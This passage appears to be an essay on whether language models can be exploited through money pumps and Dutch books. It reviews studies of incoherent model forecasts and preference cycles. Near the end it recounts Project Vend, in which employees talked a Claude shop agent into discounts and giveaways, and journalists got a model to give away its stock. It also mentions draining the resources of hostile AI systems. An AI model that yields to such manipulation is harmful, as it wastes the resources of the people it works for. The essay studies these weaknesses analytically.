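The money pump index measures the size of an inconsistency as a share of what the consumer spends. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, credits it to Echenique and colleagues, who introduced it in 2011. For a cycle of purchases in which the consumer buys basket x_i at prices p_i, it is

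index = Σ p_i · (x_i − x_{i+1}) / Σ p_i · x_i

where the basket after the last one is the first. The top line adds up how much more the consumer paid for each basket than the next one in the cycle would have cost at the same prices.

One of Kader's examples has two purchases. In the first, the consumer pays 11 for basket 1 when basket 2 would have cost 8. In the second, they pay 9 for basket 2 when basket 1 would have cost 7. So they paid 3 more to have basket 1 instead of basket 2, and then 2 more to have basket 2 instead of basket 1. A trader who bought each basket at its lower price would spend 8 + 7 = 15 on goods the consumer bought for 20. The profit is 5, and the index is 5/20, or 25%.

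A third purchase in the example creates two more cycles, with indices of 12.5% and 20%, and the average of all three is about 19%. This average quickly becomes hard to compute as purchases are added, because 25 purchases allow about 1.18 trillion cycles of length ten alone. Kader therefore estimates it from random samples. In shopping records from 396 households with inconsistent purchases, the estimates were close to those from an older shortcut that counts only cycles of up to four purchases.

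An experimenter could compute the same index for a model by giving it a budget and varying the prices. But the index assumes that all the purchases reflect one set of tastes. If the model could read about basket 1 when it chose basket 2, one could argue that the record had changed the model's tastes. The index would still show how much the model overpaid by a fixed standard, but overpaying by that standard wouldn't alone make it inconsistent. A model that samples its answers will also produce some cycles by chance.

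Andrews and Sarkar's measure for probabilities is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee per unit staked. In the ticket trade, the trader makes 10 from two bets of 100 each, so the measure is 0.05. In one of their real examples, a model assigned probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 81.67% to the combined range instead of the sum, 78.33%. A trader who stakes a third of a unit on each part and a third against the whole is guaranteed a profit of about 0.011.

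Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' average squared forecasting errors varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more accurate of two models was usually also the less exploitable, but small differences in accuracy went with large differences in profit. Asking about more events can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so two models' scores are comparable only if both answered the same questions.

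## Are language models exploitable in one conversation, or only across many?

When Andrews and Sarkar measured how much a trader could take from a model's forecasts, they asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers. A model in a new conversation has no record of earlier trades, so a trader can start over with it as often as they like. Few traders can do this with a human customer, because a person who has just paid twice to swap contracts will remember it.

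### Cycles from predicting the next word

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that all language models are exploitable because of how they produce text. A language model picks the answer most likely to follow the text, whereas an agent that maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest expected value. Goldstein contends that these tasks are too different for a language model's choices to be consistent.

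Suppose someone asks a model to choose between two of the actions A, B and C in each of three separate conversations. The model's answers reflect four possible rankings, with the probabilities below. The last three columns show which rankings support each choice.

| Ranking, best first | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | | 0.2 | 0.2 |
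| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | | | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the model always gives its most likely answer, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. A trader can charge it a small fee for each swap, and after three swaps it will have its original option back and have paid three fees. If it instead samples its answers independently, it accepts each trade with probability 0.6, so it accepts all three in a row with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216.

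Sampling protects the model only if the trader gives up after a refusal. A persistent trader repeats the offer in a new conversation, and needs five offers on average to collect all three fees. Even a model with one stable ranking loses money this way. Suppose it chooses A over B 88% of the time, and the fee is too small to change that rate. The trader needs about one offer to get the model to pay to swap B for A, and about eight to get it to pay to swap back. So when a model samples its answers, losing money across conversations is poor evidence that its preferences are circular.

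Goldstein constructs a Dutch book the same way. A and B are two claims that can't both be true, and the model is unsure which of three forecasts is right.

| Forecast | Model's probability for the forecast | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Asked about each claim separately, the model gives the first forecast's answers, 30% for A and 40% for B. But it answers 30% for "A or B", because two of the forecasts give that figure and their combined probability is 0.6. Suppose each ticket pays 100 if its claim is true. The model will then buy a ticket on A for 30 and one on B for 40, and sell one on "A or B" for 30. The payouts always cancel, so the model loses 40, the difference between the 70 it pays and the 30 it receives.

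A person who was unsure between these forecasts would average them, giving 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which add up correctly. Goldstein thinks a language model can't do the same because it outputs the most likely answer instead of the average. But a model that writes out its reasoning can calculate the average first, which makes 21% its most likely answer for A. The example therefore applies most clearly to models that answer in one step.

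### Must a model have cycles?

Goldstein assumes that a model's answers to different questions reflect a single set of underlying probabilities, a property Goldstein calls semantic coherence. For example, if the model answers "yes" 40% of the time when asked whether A is true, it should answer "no" 40% of the time when asked whether A is false. Goldstein also assumes that the model remains uncertain about likelihoods and preferences. Goldstein thinks training makes this uncertainty likely because it rewards accurate predictions of varied text and penalises extreme predictions.

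The argument does not apply to a model that violates either assumption. For example, a model could answer some questions in the usual way and derive its other answers from those. Goldstein expects this to make the model worse at predicting text, but treats that as an empirical question.

Goldstein's conclusion is too strong even if both assumptions hold. The example with A, B and C is a version of Condorcet's paradox, in which majority voting by people with consistent rankings gives a circular result. The model resembles a committee of five, with two members who rank the options A, B, C and one member for each of the other rankings. For many other committees, majority voting does not give a circular result.

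Suppose a model ranks A first with probability 3/6, B with 2/6 and C with 1/6, then picks second place from the remaining two in proportion to those same probabilities. All six rankings are possible, and the most likely has a probability of only 1/3. Yet the model chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 67% of the time and A over C 75% of the time, so its most likely answers don't form a cycle. If we instead set the probabilities of the six rankings at random, with every combination equally likely, the most likely answers form a cycle in one case out of sixteen.

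Goldstein says that a cycle is certain once a model spreads its probability over enough rankings. A model that compares hundreds of options has many chances to produce a cycle, so most models may well have one somewhere. But whether they do depends on how their probabilities are distributed, which we can't infer from the fact that they predict words.

### The agent of the model and the agent of the context

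Goldstein concedes that a model can avoid these losses within one conversation. A capable model will say 70% for "A or B" if the transcript already contains its answers of 30% for A and 40% for B. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to be the same in every conversation, from the agent of the context, which exists only within one conversation.

The agent of the context behaves like a resolute chooser. After choosing A over B and B over C, it keeps A when the trader offers C, though in a fresh conversation it would have paid to swap A for C. Even if Gustafsson is right that this isn't rational, the trader can't collect the last fee. Goldstein leaves open whether the agent's first answers give it coherent preferences or override circular ones that it still has.

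The model's final ranking depends on which questions come first. With the probabilities in Goldstein's example, the model ranks A at the top if a trader starts by asking it to choose between A and B, then between B and C. Starting with B or C and then C or A puts B at the top, and starting with C or A and then A or B puts C there. So a trader who can't pump the model can still influence what it ends up with. A seller with too much C in stock, for example, could use the order that favors C, even though the model wouldn't have made a bad trade by the standards of its own conversation.

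Treating the transcript as the state does not protect a model from exploitation across fresh conversations. The professor in the dean's office had three payments on record, but a fresh conversation contains no such record, so the fourth offer can repeat the text of the first exactly. The state is then the same, and the model accepts with the same probability. The three swaps in the cycle are offered in different texts, but these differ only in which options they mention. That difference is no better an excuse than Herb's, and it doesn't stop the payments.

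Treating the transcript as the outcome doesn't help either. Each of the three transcripts contains one purchase that looks sensible by itself, and the loss shows up only in the balance of the account used for all three purchases.

### Who loses, and did one agent make the trades?

Suppose the three conversations serve three customers, each with their own money. One pays a fee to switch from contract B to A, another from C to B, and the third from A to C. Each customer has paid for a contract that the model preferred to the one they had. The trader has collected three fees, but no customer has ended up with the contract they started with. If all three conversations spend one company's money instead, the company has paid three fees and ends up with its original contract.

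It is harder to say whether one agent made all these trades. A trader could exploit a bank in the same way if it had three clerks with different preferences. Each clerk might be consistent, and the bank would be at fault for letting them trade from one account without checking its books. A model's conversations have more in common than the clerks do, because they run on the same weights. The model is more like a single clerk who forgets each trade as soon as it is over. Goldstein raises a similar question about a person whose bets are coherent only while they remember their earlier ones.

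Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests giving a model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, and testing its consistency within that role, because it isn't clear that a model's answers should agree across roles. Andrews cites evidence that giving a model specialist personas makes its purchases substantially less consistent. For a company that lets models spend its money, though, it is better to test consistency across all the roles that share an account, because a buyer and a treasurer can lose money between them even if each is consistent.

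It is also unclear what the loss proves, because across fresh conversations the trader remembers the earlier trades and the model doesn't. Rabinowicz describes exploitation as the work of a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent does. Goldstein replies that the bookie in the Dutch book needs no extra information about the claims. That is true, but the bookie does know which bets the model has already made. To remove this advantage, the trader could describe the whole series of offers in every conversation. If the model still accepted each one, ignorance of the other trades would be a poor explanation for the loss.

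Goldstein goes further and says that a model would keep accepting such trades even if it knew it was exploitable. This seems doubtful, because unless that knowledge was already in the weights, it would have to appear in the transcript, which would change the model's choice probabilities.

### Fourteen questions, separately and together

Andrews and Sarkar's experiment shows how much it matters whether related questions share a transcript. They divided a stock's next return into four ranges and asked about every event these ranges can form except the impossible and certain ones, 14 in all. Every question included the same 60 days of past returns and the same instruction to act as a forecaster.

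The average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.002 per unit staked when each question was asked in its own session. The profit reached 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and 0.01 in 6. By comparison, the bookie in Goldstein's example makes 40 on three tickets of 100 each, or 0.133 per unit.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one query, the profit fell almost to zero, and the remainder was about the size expected from rounding. This is good evidence for Goldstein's contrast, since the weights, past returns and events were the same. But it doesn't show how the model would do against a trader who asks one question at a time. In that conversation, the model would have to answer each question before seeing the next, so it couldn't plan all its answers to fit together.

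When each query contained only two questions, the profit fell if the questions were about an event and its opposite, and rose if they were about less closely related events. In both versions, seven sessions covered the 14 events, so most of the answers that had to agree were still in different transcripts.

Random sampling wasn't the main cause of the inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question five times at temperature 1, and 95% of the questions got the same answer all five times. An answer with a probability of one half would come up five times in a row only about 3% of the time. So GPT-OSS-120B usually had one clear answer to each question, but its answers to different questions were still slightly inconsistent. Goldstein's explanation requires a model that is undecided between several forecasts, and GPT-OSS-120B doesn't seem to be.

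A shared piece of text can also make a model more exploitable. Andrews and Sarkar tried seven short, irrelevant notes from the person asking, such as a remark about having had coffee that morning, and most of them increased the guaranteed profit. Two of the largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the writer admitted knowing little about forecasting but gave a gut estimate of around 70%.

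A remark like this could cause a sure loss. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event 30% and its opposite 70%, and the remark moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 34% and 70%. A trader can then sell the model a ticket on each outcome for a total of 104 and will have to pay out exactly 100. The trader's profit is 4 on 200 staked, or 0.02 per unit, which is ten times the average for GPT-OSS-120B without the notes.

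Useful information didn't reliably reduce the profit either. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the profit, but giving it a procedure for turning those frequencies into a forecast raised the profit. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it more. The headline may well have justified a different forecast, but not one whose probabilities didn't add up.

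### Do models have circular preferences?

The evidence for circular preferences is weaker than the evidence for inconsistent probabilities. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments, with each choice in an isolated session. Whenever a model preferred one investment to a second and the second to a third, they checked whether it also preferred the first to the third. Eleven of the models did so between 95.7% and 100% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7% of the time.

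Earlier models also did fairly well. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that Llama 2 and 3 were generally free of cycles, and that only the versions trained for chat or instructions had violations. This is surprising if text prediction causes cycles, since the versions without that training are purer text predictors. Andrews also describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. It averaged above 0.997 on a scale where 1 means complete consistency, though the study used relatively few budgets.

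Buchanan and Foster's method may make the models look harder to exploit than they are, because it averages each model's preferences over both orders of the menu. Averaging is a sensible way to measure what a model prefers, but a trader can choose the order. Suppose a model favours investment A over B by a logit gap of 1 and adds 3 to whichever is listed first. With B first, B leads by 2, so a model that holds A will pay a small fee to switch to B. With A first, A leads by 4, so the model will pay again to switch back. The average still shows a preference for A, with no cycle.

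When two investments were identical, most of the models strongly favoured one position on the menu. Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in this, since the model gets the same investment whichever label it picks. A trader could still charge the model for swapping between nearly equal investments. Each fee would have to be small, because the bias matters only when the options are almost equally good, but the trader could charge it many times in fresh conversations.

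Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others also shifted the models' choices between the original two. Gemma 4's score corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds of choosing one over the other, compared with about 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models usually still preferred the same one, but when two options are close, a trader might be able to reverse the preference by adding a bad third option.

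In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles outside finance. They gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. Each set of choices covered all 21 pairings of seven principles. Five models, six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 60 sets.

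A single ranking fitted 36 of these sets, and the other 24 contained at least one cycle. This standard is stricter than Buchanan and Foster's because seven principles form 35 groups of three, and one cycle anywhere makes the whole set fail. If the groups were independent and each had a 98.6% chance of being free of cycles, 60% of sets would pass. So although these results look much worse, the two studies may disagree less about how common cycles are than it appears from their headline figures.

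Wasson and colleagues also tested whether the choices could come from a mixture of rankings, as Goldstein's argument assumes. A mixture can't produce every set of probabilities. For example, if a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, then every ranking in the mixture must put x as worse than z, so the model must always judge x worse than z too. A mixture fitted 13 of the 60 sets. The cycles in at least 11 of the 24 sets that had them must therefore have a different cause from the one Goldstein describes.

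The assumption of uncertainty also fails in some cases. In six of its twelve sets, GPT-5.2 followed a single ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, so its most likely answers contained no cycle.

Swapping the order of the stories changed the ranking of the violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, the swap moved physical harm from worst to second least bad in Grok's ranking.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged the choices over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent moral ranking. For three of these models, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any of their individual sets. Buchanan and Foster's averages could mislead in the same way, although they combined only two versions of the same menu rather than different stories.

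All five models in the moral study answered with reasoning turned off, and Buchanan and Foster used models that don't reason before answering. *Sparks of Rationality* found that models followed the axioms of expected utility more closely when allowed to reason. In some of its tests for cycles, models compared options such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that costs a life, and staying silent at the cost of a life.

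Reasoning can protect a model from exploitation across separate conversations, even if it has no memory of earlier ones. A model that calculates each option's expected payoff and picks the highest will rank the options the same way every time, provided it makes the same calculation. In the study, reasoning models tended to maximise expected money even when not told to. This helps less with moral choices, which often have no obvious number to calculate.

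The protection also fails if the trader can write part of the transcript. When the researchers told a model to act as if it felt fear, it stopped gambling almost entirely. Suppose a model maximises expected money in a neutral conversation. There, it will pay to swap a sure 50 for a 60% chance of 100. In a conversation where the trader tells it to act as if it felt fear, it may pay to swap back. The trader's two prompts produce two valuations, though the model ranks the options consistently under each.

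Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed in 2025 how to exploit models' incoherent probabilities with Dutch books and their circular preferences with money pumps. This shows that some models have exploitable cycles, which is a weaker claim than Goldstein's that all models must have them.

### Losing money without a cycle

A customer can take money from a model without leading it through a cycle of trades. In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran in 2025 with the testing company Andon Labs, a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's office. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave some goods away. It also sold metal cubes below cost. A shop that buys a cube for 50 and sells it for 40 loses 10 on that sale, even if it never buys the cube back.

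The employees got their discounts by adding text to the transcript. Their requests contained no new information about what the goods had cost, and the shop was supposed to make a profit. Unlike in a money pump, a single trade was enough to leave the owner worse off, and the model could have detected the loss by comparing the price with the cost.

One episode looks more like a broken plan. An employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense because nearly all of the customers worked at Anthropic. The model announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. If the plan was still in its transcript and the model now preferred to give discounts, it was dynamically inconsistent. But the plan may no longer have been there.

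The shop did better after Anthropic switched to newer models, gave them better tools and had them check costs before quoting a price. But when *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the model to give away its stock.

A deployer therefore needs the model to remember its trades without being swayed by everything a customer has said. The deployer could start a fresh conversation for each customer and include a ledger of what the account holds, has paid and has turned down. The ledger would let the model recognise the third swap in a cycle without exposing it to the previous customer's arguments for a discount. A new customer could still make the same arguments, so the deployer would also need a firm rule against selling below cost.

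Goldstein sees an advantage in models that lack such a record. If AI systems ever turned against humans, people could use money pumps to drain the systems' resources, and shorter conversations might make this easier. But a system able to manage those resources could probably keep a record too.
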